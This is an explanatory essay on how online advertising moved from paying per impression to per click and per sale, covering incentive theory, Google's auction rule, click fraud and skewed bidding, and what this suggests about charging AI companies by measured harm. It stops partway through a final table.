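# Paying for Impressions, Clicks and Sales: What Online Advertising Suggests About Paying AI Companies by Measured Harm

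## What a payment metric is and how it steers behaviour

Online advertising is the business of showing paid messages to people who use websites, search engines and apps. A typical sale involves four parties. An advertiser, such as a shoe company, wants to reach possible buyers. A publisher, such as a newspaper's website, has pages where an advertisement can appear. A platform, such as Google, runs the auction that matches advertisers with publishers and keeps a share of the money. The viewer sees the advertisement and usually pays nothing. Google is both publisher and platform on its own search pages, as Meta is on Facebook and Instagram.

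A payment metric is the quantity that a buyer and seller agree to base the bill on. Online advertising has mainly used three, introduced one after another from 1994 onwards.

An impression is one showing of one advertisement to one person. According to Google's *Impressions*, each appearance on a results page or partner site counts, even if only part of the advertisement shows. The viewer does not have to look at it. Google counts a "served" impression when the server sends the advertisement out, and a "downloaded" impression when the advertisement starts to load on someone's device. Under cost per thousand impressions (CPM), the advertiser pays for showings, whatever the viewer does.

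A click takes the viewer to the advertiser's site, and the click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click. Under cost per click (CPC), the advertiser pays only when someone clicks. As Google's *Cost-per-click (CPC)* explains, the advertiser sets a maximum price and often pays less, sometimes much less.

A conversion is an action the advertiser wants a person to take after clicking an ad. Google's *Conversion tracking* gives purchases, newsletter sign-ups, phone calls and downloads as examples. Under cost per action (CPA), the advertiser pays only when the tracking system records a conversion.

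As an invented example, suppose a publisher shows a shoe advertisement 100,000 times, 500 people click and ten of them buy. The publisher could charge the same $400 as $4 per thousand impressions (CPM), 80 cents per click (CPC) or $40 per sale (CPA). If the same 500 people click but nobody buys because they dislike the shoes, the publisher still earns $400 under CPM or CPC, but nothing under CPA. The choice of metric therefore determines who loses money when the advertising fails, and so who has a reason to do something about it. *Pricing Models for Online Advertising*, a theoretical paper, treats CPM as payment for an input and CPC as payment for performance. It finds that the better choice depends on how uncertain the environment is, how valuable the advertising is, what it costs to show it to the wrong people, and how well the advertiser's and publisher's interests already match.

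### The bill, the optimisation target and the staff target

Companies often don't try to increase exactly what they bill for. The optimisation target is the quantity that a system or team tries to increase, and modern advertising platforms let the advertiser choose it separately from the payment metric. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, now carries advertisements, and OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Conversion-Optimized Campaigns*, presents the target and the metric side by side. An OpenAI help page with almost the same title, *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, adds an option to pay by impression while aiming for conversions.

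| Type of ChatGPT campaign | What the advertiser pays for | What the platform tries to find |
|---|---|---|
| CPM | Every thousand impressions | Broad reach |
| CPC | Each valid click | People likely to click |
| Conversion-optimised, click billing | Each valid click | Clicks likely to lead to the chosen conversion |
| Conversion-optimised, impression billing | Impressions | Conversions that follow a view or a click |

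In the two conversion-optimised rows, the advertiser enters a bid for a conversion, say $100, but never pays it. The platform estimates how likely a person is to convert and uses that estimate to set the bid for their attention. In the simplest version, a 2 per cent chance of a $100 sale would justify bidding about $2 for the click. Google's *Target CPA bidding* describes a similar arrangement, though the name can be confusing. The advertiser sets a target cost per action, and Google raises and lowers bids per click to try to meet it.

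Meta's system has separate settings for what the advertiser pays for ("billing_event") and what result Meta pursues ("optimization_goal"). In an example from Meta's *Bidding overview*, an advertiser promotes an app with two campaigns and pays for impressions in both. $10 buys about 1,000 daily unique views when the goal is reach, and about one new install when the goal is installs. The billing event is the same, but Meta shows the advertisement to different people. Meta no longer lets advertisers set both the billing event and the goal to installs, and its *Cost Per Action Ads* directs app advertisers to impression billing instead.

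A company also judges its staff by targets, and these can differ from both what it bills for and the setting in the software. Advertisers on Instagram do not buy minutes of users' time, but Meta's engineers were given goals for engagement, meaning how much people use a product, because a user who stays longer sees more advertisements. In 2026, at the first trial in a group of lawsuits over the design of social media, the plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors internal "milestones" for daily Instagram use that rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026, according to the Daily Journal. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disputed the lawyer's reading of them but accepted that staff had once had goals for time spent (Fortune, 2026). In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, he conceded having set employees goals to increase the time teenagers spent on the platform (Fortune,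 2026).

### Why stronger pay for one measure can be worse

Economists study this kind of problem as one between a principal, who pays, and an agent, who does the work and whose effort the principal cannot fully observe. The simplest contract is a straight line:

w = a + b·m

Here w is the agent's pay, a is a fixed sum, m is the measured quantity and b is how much each unit of m adds. If the agent has only one task, the argument for a large b is strong. The main reason to limit b is that m may depend partly on luck, which exposes the agent to risk. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked what happens when the agent has several tasks and m captures only some of them.

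One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Let t₁ be effort spent on the basic skills in the test and t₂ effort spent on teaching pupils to think and write, which the test leaves out. The numbers that follow are made up, but the structure is theirs. Say the personal cost of effort to the teacher is

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂)

The squared terms make each task more tiring the longer it goes on, and the product term makes each task more tiring the more time the teacher spends on the other. The last term is the satisfaction that leads people to teach even without a bonus. The teacher picks t₁ and t₂ to maximise b·t₁ − C, which requires t₁ + ½t₂ = 6 + b and t₂ + ½t₁ = 6, so t₁ = 4 + 4b/3 and t₂ = 4 − 2b/3. Suppose also that pupils need both kinds of teaching, so that their gain is t₁ multiplied by t₂.

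| Bonus rate b | Effort on tested skills | Effort on untested skills | What pupils gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Test scores rise in every row. A small bonus helps the pupils somewhat, but a larger one cancels that benefit. At b = 6 the teacher works 50% harder than at the start, and the pupils gain nothing. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the scheme had worked.

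Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for the best bonus rate in this situation is

b = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the principal. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes the other harder, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measure. The subtraction in the numerator means the bonus should be weaker when the unmeasured task is more valuable or the two tasks compete more. For the teacher above, ignoring risk, the formula gives a bonus of about 0.86. That is below 1.5, the bonus at which pupils gain most, because the formula also counts the burden of the teacher's effort.

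Holmstrom and Milgrom's starker result concerns a building contractor. A homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The result assumes that the contractor finds an hour equally tiring whichever task it goes to, and will work up to some limit for a fixed fee. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the contractor to spend every hour on punctuality, while a penalty for punctuality would lead the contractor to neglect the schedule. With a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer one task over the other and can simply follow the homeowner's wishes. The best contract therefore sets b at zero, and Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this holds even when the contractor does not mind risk.

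That argument depends heavily on the assumption about willingness. A contractor who did nothing without a bonus would not be worth hiring on a flat fee, and it is unclear how many companies resemble the conscientious builder. Still, the theory fits some common pay practices. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where a franchisee who owns the outlet keeps at least 90 per cent of each extra dollar of sales, while the salaried manager of a near-identical company-owned outlet typically gets no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The franchisee already has a reason to look after the long-run value of the business, but the manager does not, and a strong sales bonus would make the manager more likely to neglect it.

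Their paper also suggests two remedies other than better measurement. A principal can encourage a neglected task by cutting the reward for whatever competes with it. If the tasks can be separated, the principal can also give the easily measured work to one person on strong incentives and the rest to someone else on a fixed wage.

Where no perfect measure exists, the principal has to compare imperfect ones. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) compares them by risk and distortion. Risk is the part of a measure that moves for reasons outside the agent's control. Distortion is the gap between what raises the measure and what raises the thing the principal wants. An advertiser who wants profit could pay a publisher by clicks, which the publisher can influence directly, but some clicks come from people who will never buy. Or the advertiser could pay by total company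 profit, which is the goal itself but also depends on the weather, the product and the competition. Goodhart's law is the general warning about relying on imperfect measures. Goodhart (2006) applies it to economic policy, where a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* gives the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

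### The proposal: income that falls as harm rises

Sales of artificial intelligence (AI) involve different parties. A developer trains a model, and a deployer, sometimes the developer itself, offers a product built on it. The customer pays for the product, the user uses it, and a third party is affected without taking part. If a software firm builds a support chatbot on an OpenAI model and sells it to an airline, OpenAI is the developer, the software firm is the deployer, the airline is the customer and the passenger is the user. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and deployer. A subscriber is both customer and user, whereas someone on the free tier is only a user, and the paying customer may be an advertiser.

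AI companies mostly earn more when people use their products more. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), listed subscriptions, usage charges and a free tier supported by advertising, and wrote, "Adoption drives revenue". In another post, Friar wrote that revenue from growing use pays for the next generation of research and infrastructure, and OpenAI has described the same cycle elsewhere. Use and revenue are less closely linked for a flat subscription than for a metered service, because a subscriber who doubles their use pays no more that month and costs more to serve. With subscriptions, use raises revenue by leading people to sign up and stay.

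TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* relays a report that some large customers pay only for successes, such as a support conversation that the AI handles from start to finish. This brings the payment metric closer to what the customer wants, but OpenAI still gets paid for a conversation that leaves the user worse off, as long as the ticket closes.

Under the proposal, an AI company's income would still rise with use or results, but it would fall as a harm metric rose. A harm metric is a defined, countable measure of damage to users or others. A harm charge is any cost that grows with such a metric, such as a tax, court damages, an insurance premium or a contract penalty. The argument for a harm charge follows from the teacher example. A company that earns from use and loses nothing from harm has a bonus for increasing use but none for preventing harm,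 and the two tasks can compete. In 2025 OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT to appeal to more people, which also made it riskier for some of them, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times report carried by The Star.

The same theory implies that when effort moves freely between tasks, as in the contractor's case, a charge that is small compared with the revenue from use would shift no effort. Charging for some harms and not others would create a new version of the original problem. A company that pays for each recorded crisis in a conversation, but nothing when a user gradually becomes dependent, has reason to move its attention from preventing dependence to preventing crises.

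Advertising is a precedent for charging AI companies by measured harm only if changing the payment metric changed what platforms did, not just how they billed. The ChatGPT and Meta campaigns cast doubt on this, because their optimisation target moved to sales while advertisers still paid for clicks or impressions. If better sales data caused the change in behaviour, the lesson for AI would be about what companies measure and optimise, and a charge would matter mainly as a way to force them to measure harm and optimise to reduce it.

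Newer measures are not necessarily better than the ones they replace. A recorded sale is worth paying for only if the advertisement caused it, and an advertiser who pays for sales that would have happened anyway has swapped one distorted measure for another. Harm is often even harder to attribute, because a person in distress may have been distressed before opening the chatbot.

Advertisers wanted better measures because they were losing their own money on useless impressions, and they could take their budgets elsewhere. Much of the harm from an AI product falls on users who pay nothing or on third parties who never chose it, so someone else, perhaps a court, a tax authority or an insurer, would have to take the advertiser's role. That party would also have more trouble checking the count. An advertiser can compare a platform's sales count with its own sales records, whereas an AI company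 charged for harm would gain from a low count and holds the conversation logs. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when an agent can manipulate a measure, the principal has to weigh the gain in honest effort against the effort wasted on manipulation, which argues for a smaller charge than the harm alone would justify.

In online advertising, the viewer most resembles the user of a free chatbot, and none of the three payment metrics was designed to benefit the viewer. An advertiser who pays $40 per sale has much more reason to care whether the shoes sold than whether the buyer needed them.

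## From paying per impression to paying per click, 1994 to 2002

The first web banners were not priced by any metric. In October 1994 HotWired, the online offshoot of the magazine *Wired*, charged the telephone company AT&T $30,000 for a place on one section of its site for three months. HotWired's chief executive at the time recalled in Digiday's *How the Banner Ad Was Born* that the company had more or less guessed the figure. Few people saw the banner, but at first 44 per cent of those who did clicked on it. To find out how often a site had shown an advertisement, advertising agency staff went through its log files with a highlighter pen.

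Publishers soon adopted CPM, the price per thousand impressions already used in print and television. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) reports that they negotiated each contract separately and usually asked for at least a few thousand dollars a month, so new advertisers arrived slowly. In prices collected by the computer scientist Henning Schulzrinne, Yahoo, then a directory of websites, reported in 1998 that it charged about $6 per thousand for banners anywhere on its network and about $90 for highly targeted ones. Another quotation in the collection gives an average of about $36. When the market fell, Yahoo halved its list price for general banners from $16 to $8, and one seller reported a drop from about $85 in 2000 to $1 or $1.50 in 2001. For comparison, prime-time television cost about $17 per thousand viewers.

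Under CPM, a publisher's income is page views times advertisements per page times the price per showing. For example, a hypothetical site with a million page views a month and one banner per page at $10 CPM earns $10,000 a month. If the publisher splits every article over two pages, or adds a second banner to each page, income doubles without any new readers. The price should fall once advertisers notice that people have stopped looking at banners, but every site that sells banners shares that loss, while the extra income goes to the site that added one.

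The click-through rate on banners fell from between 15 and 20 per cent to under half a per cent, according to Chris Kelly of the web portal Excite@Home in a talk published as Kelly (2002), in *Business Models Based on Advertising*. Kelly attributed the fall to the novelty wearing off, so clutter explains at most part of it. Publishers responded with larger and more intrusive formats, which sold for more. Unicast, which licensed the technology for one such format, told reporters that publishers charged $35 to $90 per thousand impressions for it and that about 6 per cent of viewers clicked. Kelly described pornography sites whose windows kept reopening when visitors tried to close them, and said that mainstream advertisers had begun to use similar tricks. Google later called pop-ups abusive in its annual report, *Form 10-K for the fiscal year ended December 31, 2004*.

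### Charging for the click

Histories of the trade usually date the change to paying per click to 1996, when Procter & Gamble, the largest consumer advertiser in the United States, got Yahoo to charge it only for clicks. Yahoo! (1996) announced the campaign on 8 May but did not mention how Procter & Gamble would pay. A Yahoo executive praised banners for "brand awareness, recall and site traffic", but clicks measure only the traffic. *Pricing of Advertisements on the Internet* (Balachander and Kannan, 2007) instead credits CDNow, an online music shop, with introducing payment by click.

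Most publishers resisted being paid by the click. As Kelly explained, a site that earned money only from clicks could not forecast what a deal would bring in. It also did not control the advertisement, and a dull one would take up space on its pages and earn nothing. According to Sundararajan's *Pricing Digital Marketing*, only about a fifth of online advertising in 2001 was priced even partly on performance.

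The search engine GoTo.com, later renamed Overture, got round the forecasting problem by letting advertisers set the price themselves. Accounts differ on whether it opened in 1997 or 1998. Advertisers chose a search term and named a price per click, and the site ranked their results by price. In April 2000 a search for "golf clubs" produced 240 results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pay-Per-Click Concept Gets GoTo.com Farther*. The top site paid $1.48 per click and the hundredth paid one cent. Revenue rose from $19,000 in the second quarter of 1998 to $3.6 million a year later, as InternetNews' *GoTo.com Going in Right Direction* reported. Advertisers no longer needed a salesperson or a large budget, and the search term showed what the person wanted at that moment, which a banner on a news page could not do.

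One weakness of the auction was that each advertiser paid what it had bid, which made prices unstable. Edelman and colleagues give an example with two places on the page, the upper one worth 200 clicks an hour and the lower one 100. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The second bids $2.01 to be sure of a place, the first bids $2.02 to stay above it, the second answers with $2.03, and so on. At about $3 the second advertiser does better to drop back to $2.01 and take the lower place. The first follows it down, and the climb starts again. *Bidding for Sponsored Link Advertisements at Internet Search Engines* (Edelman, 2006) found this pattern in real bids. On 17 June 2002 the bids in one keyword market climbed from $5.92 in the early morning to $10.02 just before midnight, when one bidder dropped to $5.12 and another to $5.13. Advertisers spent money on bidding robots that did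 nothing for buyers or sellers of the advertised goods.

The other weakness was the ranking. Cohen wrote in the *Time* article *Search Engines* that "cold, hard cash" decided the order. An advertiser could bid high on a popular but unrelated search term at little risk, because it paid only for clicks. Under CPM, an advertiser paid even when its ad was shown to the wrong people.

### Google's ranking rule

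Google first charged advertisers by the impression. In early 2000 its sales staff began selling text advertisements above the search results at a price per thousand impressions (CPM). That October it opened AdWords, a self-service system for smaller advertisements beside the results, at $10 to $15 per thousand with a $50 minimum, according to InternetNews' *Google Launches Self-Service Ad Program* (2000). On 20 February 2002 Google announced a version of AdWords that charged by the click (Google, 2002). It kept selling the advertisements above the results by CPM until it ended that programme in January 2004.

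Google's rule differed from GoTo's in both the ranking and the price. Varian (2009), in *Online Ad Auctions*, an account by Google's own chief economist, sets it out in this order:

1. Each advertiser bids the most it will pay for a click.
2. The search engine estimates how likely people are to click on each advertisement.
3. It multiplies bid by click-through rate and puts the advertisement with the highest product at the top.
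4. Each advertiser pays, per click, the smallest amount that would have kept its place.

If b is a bid and e a click-through rate, the advertiser in place s pays

p = (b of the next ad × e of the next ad) / (e of its own ad)

Suppose advertiser A bids $1.00 per click and 1 per cent of viewers click on its advertisement, while B bids $0.40 and 4 per cent click. In a thousand showings, Google could earn up to $10 from A's 10 clicks and up to $16 from B's 40, so B takes the top place despite its lower bid. To keep that place, B must pay at least enough per click for its 40 clicks to bring in A's $10, which is ($1.00 × 0.01) / 0.04 = $0.25.

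With only one place to sell, the two rules compare as follows. In the GoTo row, A bids just enough to beat B.

| Rule | Who appears | Price per click | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Search engine earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoTo: highest bid wins | A | about $0.41 | 10 | about $4 |
| Google: highest bid × click-through rate wins | B | $0.25 | 40 | $10 |

Google earns more than twice as much from the same page, four times as many searchers find an advertisement they want to click on, and the winning advertiser pays less per click than it offered. Only A is worse off, and it could get the place back by bidding more than $1.60 or by writing a better advertisement. If A's click-through rate rose to 2 per cent, its product would be $20, so it would win at its old bid and pay $0.80 per click.

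B also has a reason to improve its advertisement. If its click-through rate rises from 4 to 5 per cent, its price per click falls to $0.20, so it gets 50 clicks for the $10 that used to buy 40. B pays $10 per thousand showings whatever its click-through rate, as long as it stays on top and A does not change. Advertisers saw a price per click, but the formula charged them for the space they occupied, at a rate set by the best advertisement they had displaced. They therefore paid again for showing people something they would ignore, which they had not done under GoTo's rule.

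Balachander and Kannan modelled two advertisers bidding for one place. Everyone earned the same profits whether the publisher auctioned impressions or auctioned clicks and ranked advertisers by bid times click-through rate. An advertiser who knows that 4 per cent of viewers will click can offer $0.40 a click or $16 per thousand showings, which comes to the same amount. In the model, advertisers gained more from the publisher's ability to target the right people than from the choice between clicks and impressions. Balachander and Kannan also found that GoTo's cruder ranking can earn the publisher more in search advertising than Google's, although they cite a simulation by other researchers in which ranking by expected revenue did at least as well. The $4 and $10 in the table apply only to those particular bids, and advertisers would change their bids if the rule changed.

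#### How much of the change came from the click

Google's revenue was $19 million in 2000, $86 million in 2001 and $440 million in 2002, the year it switched to charging by click. These figures are weak evidence that the switch increased revenue. Revenue grew fivefold in 2002, but it had already grown 4.5-fold in 2001, when Google still charged by impression. Google also began placing advertisements on partner sites in the same quarter as it introduced click pricing. Its cost of revenue, which includes payments to those partners, rose from $14 million in 2001 to $132 million in 2002, so Google passed on a good part of its 2002 revenue to them.

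The click-through rates are just as ambiguous. *When Small Is Better* (Hurwicz, 2002) reported that AdWords, while it still cost $8 to $15 per thousand showings, had click-through rates four to five times the standard for banners. A year after AdWords switched to charging by the click, Google claimed rates at least five times the banner average. These are rough company figures, but they suggest that matching text advertisements to search terms had produced most of the improvement before the switch. Advertisers who pay by impression also benefit from relevance, since at $10 per thousand showings a 1 per cent click-through rate means $1 per visitor and a 4 per cent rate means 25 cents.

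Yahoo offers a partial comparison. After buying Overture, it adopted Google's practice of charging each advertiser according to the next bid down, but in 2006 it still ranked advertisements by bid alone, as Edelman and colleagues noted. Both companies billed by the click, but only Google ranked advertisements by whether people wanted them. Billing by the click did not force that choice, but it made the choice profitable, because a search engine paid this way earns nothing from an advertisement that nobody clicks on. Google acted on this sooner than Yahoo.

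A click is also only a rough sign of relevance. Unicast's intrusive format had a 6 per cent click-through rate and would have ranked very well under Google's formula. Google kept such advertisements off its results pages with separate rules, which allowed only a few short lines of text per advertisement and no more than eight of the small advertisements on a page. According to Hurwicz, Google believed that more intrusive advertising would drive its users away.

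The formula also doesn't reward an advertiser for sparing people a pointless visit. Suppose B adds its price to its advertisement, and half the people who would have clicked see that they can't afford the product. B now gets 20 clicks per thousand impressions instead of 40, but each is twice as likely to lead to a sale, so B can afford to bid $0.80. Its bid multiplied by its clicks per thousand is still $16, so it still wins, and its price per click doubles to $0.50. B pays the same $10 for the same number of buyers and Google earns the same, so nobody in the auction gains or loses from the time those twenty people saved.

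### Who carried the risk

Moving the bill from the showing to the click moved one particular loss from the advertiser to the publisher.

| What goes wrong | Who loses under CPM | Who loses under CPC |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people visit the page | Publisher | Publisher |
| People see the advertisement and ignore it | Advertiser | Publisher |
| People click but do not buy | Advertiser | Advertiser |
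| A robot clicks | Advertiser, if the showing counts | Advertiser, unless the platform spots it |

Sundararajan's model explains why a publisher might accept the loss in the second row. Its contract combines a fixed fee with a share of the measured result, like the straight-line pay formula in the previous section. In the model, the advertiser dislikes risk, but the publisher does not mind it because a publisher that runs many campaigns can offset failures with successes. The advertiser will therefore pay a little extra on average to avoid the chance of paying for nothing, and offering performance pricing always raises the publisher's profit. However, performance pricing cannot screen out clients with poor advertisements, a problem Google handled by showing those advertisements less often.

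Real publishers were in a weaker position than the one in the model. A small site with three advertisers could not pool much risk. Sundararajan cites an industry estimate that publishers selling banners by performance earned about 35 per cent less than they would have from comparable CPM deals. Google's risk was small because thousands of advertisers competed for every popular search term, so it could replace a failing advertisement within days.

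#### When theory favours one or the other

The general theory of incentives gives a fair idea of which way each of the four factors in *Pricing Models for Online Advertising* pulls.

When clicks vary for reasons the publisher can't influence, such as the season or a badly written advertisement, a publisher paid by the click would want compensation for that risk. This favours CPM, but the risk matters less to a publisher large enough to pool it.

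Paying per click is more attractive when showing ads to the wrong people is costly or when the advertising is valuable, provided that the publisher's effort affects who sees the ads. The advertiser cannot see how the publisher chooses an audience, and a publisher paid the same for any audience has little reason to choose carefully. According to Balachander and Kannan's summary, Hu (2004) finds that paying per click is best in this situation even when both sides dislike risk.

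The case for CPC is weaker when the publisher's and advertiser's interests already match. A specialist magazine that would lose readers if it ran irrelevant advertisements will choose suitable ones under either metric, and under CPM it doesn't bear the risk that few readers will click.

A fifth consideration is what the advertiser wants. Companies such as Amazon and eBay usually prefer CPC, according to Zhu and Wilbur, because they sell online and can compare the cost of a click with the profit from it. A soft-drink maker wants people to remember its name in a shop next week, and it can learn almost nothing about that from clicks. The Internet Advertising Bureau (IAB), the publishers' trade body, argued from its own study that a single showing could raise brand awareness and intention to buy. The IAB had an obvious interest in this result because its members sold showings, but clicks are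 still a poor measure of those effects. *Ad Pricing*, a column in the trade publication ClickZ, complained that the industry's fixation on click-through rates had led to $1 CPMs and turned the web into a sales channel of little use for anything else.

### Click fraud

Paying per click gave people a reason to fake clicks. Click fraud means clicking on an advertisement, by hand or with software, without being interested in what it offers, in order to cost the advertiser money or to earn money from the click.

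One motive for false clicks was to exhaust a competitor's budget. Suppose B has a daily budget of $50 and pays $0.25 a click. A competitor who clicks 200 times in the morning uses up the budget, so B's advertisement disappears until the next day and the competitor's moves up the page. Hurwicz reported that some companies had already set up robots to click on their competitors' AdWords advertisements, in order to use up the showings those competitors had paid for. Google still sold AdWords by impression at the time, so the abuse is older than the change to click pricing. Under click pricing, the advertiser also pays for each false click.

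Partner sites had a more direct motive to create false clicks. By the middle of 1999 more than 80,000 websites had joined GoTo's programme to carry its search service, according to InternetNews' *GoTo.com Claims 10,000 Advertisers*, and they earned money from the clicks they generated. Google gives its partner sites most of the fee for each click on their pages. If a site's share of a $0.25 click is 15 cents, its owner can make $15 from 100 false clicks a day. Under CPM, at $1.50 per thousand impressions, the owner would have had to reload the page 10,000 times to make the same amount.

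Google's ranking formula limits some of the damage. If a robot doubles the clicks on B's advertisement from 40 to 80 per thousand showings, B's bill at first doubles to $20. Once Google's estimate of B's click-through rate has risen to 8 per cent, B's price falls to 12.5 cents and B again pays $10 for the same 40 real visitors. This correction comes too late if a burst of clicks empties B's budget in one morning. A robot can also hurt B by searching without clicking. If it searches for B's keyword a thousand times for every thousand real searches, B's measured click-through rate falls to 2 per cent, its bid multiplied by that rate drops to $8 per thousand showings, and A takes the top place with a worse advertisement.

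The platforms defended against false clicks mainly by filtering them out. Google's developers wrote software to recognise the patterns that robots leave and took those clicks off the advertisers' bills. It is hard to establish how many false clicks get through, because a person who clicks by mistake and leaves at once looks much like a robot in the logs, and because the company that sorts the clicks also collects the money. The company has some reason to be strict, since advertisers who see many visitors and few customers will lower their bids, but this pressure works slowly and comes only from advertisers who keep good records. Filtering has since become part of the definition of what advertisers buy, as in ChatGPT's charge for each "valid" click.

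## Paying per sale, and why platforms bill for clicks but optimise for sales

Under click pricing, the advertiser still pays for visitors who leave without buying. Charging per sale would shift that loss to the platform too. Marissa Mayer, then Google's vice president for search products, called per-sale pricing "the Holy Grail", according to Agarwal, Athey and Yang's *Skewed Bidding in Pay Per Action Auctions for Online Advertising*.

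The three economists describe problems with paying per click. A hotel in Paris might pay for clicks from people searching for the celebrity Paris Hilton. A shop that advertises on rare search terms gets too few sales from any one of them to work out what a click is worth. Paying only for sales would also remove the reward for false clicks on partner sites.

### Google's trial of payment per action

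In June 2007 Google began inviting advertisers to a trial of pay-per-action advertising, its name for CPA. Advertisers defined the action, such as a sale, a lead or a page view, and set a price for it. The advertisements ran only on partner sites, whose owners chose which ones to show.

Three months later Google launched the Conversion Optimizer, an early form of conversion-optimised bidding. The advertiser told Google the most it wanted to pay for a conversion, and Google used the campaign's history to set a separate bid for each auction. The advertiser still paid by the click.

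Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2024) compare the two arrangements in a theoretical paper, *Optimized Cost Per Click in Online Advertising*. In their example, an advertiser bids $10 for a sale and the platform predicts that 10 per cent of clicks will lead to one. Under CPA the advertiser pays up to $10 when a sale happens. Under conversion-optimised bidding it pays up to $1 when someone clicks. If the prediction is right, 1,000 clicks bring 100 sales and cost at most $1,000 either way. If only 5 per cent of clicks lead to a sale, the 50 sales cost at most $500 under CPA but up to $1,000, or $20 each, under conversion-optimised bidding. Google warned advertisers that its Conversion Optimizer could push the cost per sale above their bid in this way.

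On 30 June 2008 Google announced that it would phase out the pay-per-action trial in the last week of August. It explained in *We are retiring the pay-per-action beta* (2008) that it wanted fewer overlapping products, having acquired an affiliate network along with DoubleClick. It recommended the Conversion Optimizer or the affiliate network instead. The affiliate network did charge by the sale, but only for advertisers in the United States and only on the sites of publishers Google had accepted.

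Google did not mention cheating, so the retirement is weak evidence that cheating ended the trial. The entry rules suggest another difficulty. Google had to predict conversions under both schemes, so it required advertisers to have a sales history. They needed more than 500 conversions in 30 days to join the trial, and at least 300 to use the Conversion Optimizer. This excluded small and new advertisers, who know least about what a click is worth to them and so had most to gain from paying per sale.

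### The party that pays also keeps the count

Many online sales take place on the advertiser's own site, where the platform can't observe them directly. The platform learns about them from code on the advertiser's pages, and the advertiser controls whether that code runs.

A platform that charges by the sale uses those reports both to calculate the bill and to estimate how often each advertisement leads to a sale. Without that estimate, it cannot compare a bid of $10 per sale for shoes with a bid of $500 per sale for a sofa that hardly anyone buys.

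#### Skewed bidding

Agarwal and colleagues studied auctions in which an advertiser names prices for more than one action, which most advertisers would want because they sell things of different value. The platform ranks advertisers by a score, and the winner pays only for the actions that its site reports:

score = e₁b₁ + e₂b₂

expected payment = p₁b₁ + p₂b₂

Here b₁ and b₂ are the bids for the two actions, e₁ and e₂ are the platform's estimates of how often each action follows a showing, and p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. If the estimates are right, the two sums match. If they are wrong, the advertiser gains by bidding high on the action the platform overestimates and as low as the rules allow on the other.

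Suppose a shoe shop is about to cut its prices, so many people who would only have signed up for its newsletter will make a purchase instead. Based on past weeks, the platform expects 10 sign-ups and 10 purchases per thousand showings. The shop expects 5 sign-ups and 15 purchases. It needs a score of $20 per thousand showings to win, and the minimum bid is 10 cents.

| Bids | Per sign-up | Per purchase | Score | What the shop expects to pay |
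|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | $1.00 | $1.00 | $20 | $20 |
| Skewed | $1.90 | $0.10 | $20 | $11 |

The shop cuts its bill by 45 per cent without lying, but its bids no longer reflect what a sign-up or a purchase is worth to it. The advertisers whose rates the platform has misjudged most can therefore outbid advertisers who value the space more. Advertisers who dislike risk still skew their bids, but by less. The platform can earn more when its estimates are wrong, because the errors can help a weak bidder push up the price that a strong one pays.

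#### Alternating reports

An advertiser that can also control the reports gains much more. In Agarwal and colleagues' example, the platform updates its estimates once per period, using the rates the advertiser reported in the previous period. The advertiser has two actions, A and B, and in period 1 it reports A after every showing and never reports B. The table continues the example with invented amounts, including a best rival bid of 50 cents per showing and a minimum bid of one cent.

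| Period | Platform's estimate | Bid for A | Bid for B | Score per showing | Actions reported | Paid per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A always, B never | 60 cents | 1 cent | 60 cents | Only B | 1 cent |
| 3 | A never, B always | 1 cent | 60 cents | 60 cents | Only A | 1 cent |
| 4 | A always, B never | 60 cents | 1 cent | 60 cents | Only B | 1 cent |

The advertiser wins every auction with a 60-cent score and pays one cent. The example is deliberately extreme, since no real advertisement leads to an action every time. But an advertiser can easily make an action impossible for a while, for example by breaking the link needed to complete it or marking the product as out of stock. It can even exploit the auction honestly, by putting product A on sale one month and product B the next, because it always knows which sale is coming.

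Agarwal and colleagues then looked for rules that would stop this. One rule made every advertiser report at least a minimum rate of each action and a fixed total. In the model, the advertiser who values the space most then wins, and the platform collects the proper amount. But advertisers still have to manipulate their reports to win, and their payments no longer depend on their true sales, so they lose the insurance that made payment per action attractive.

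Other researchers had proposed a method that discourages advertisers from hiding sales when a campaign has a single action. Each time the ad is shown and no sale is reported, the platform lowers its estimate of how often the ad leads to a sale. The advertiser must then raise its bid to keep its place, so an advertiser that hides a sale pays for it later, when the next sale it reports costs more. With two actions the method fails, because the advertiser can let the price rise on A and then report B, for which it has bid the minimum. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that payment per action would work better with only one action, or with limits on how much bids and reported rates can vary.

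### Why conversion-optimised bidding survives

Zhang and colleagues are more pessimistic about CPA, even with a single action. In their model, the advertiser chooses what share of its sales to report, and the platform's predictions catch up only after a delay. The advertiser in their example earns $10 on each sale and makes a sale from 10 per cent of clicks. Suppose a rival's bid is equivalent to 60 cents a click and both advertisements attract clicks at the same rate. The figures are per 1,000 clicks, which always bring the advertiser 100 real sales.

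| What happens | Predicted conversion rate | Sales reported | Price per reported sale | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
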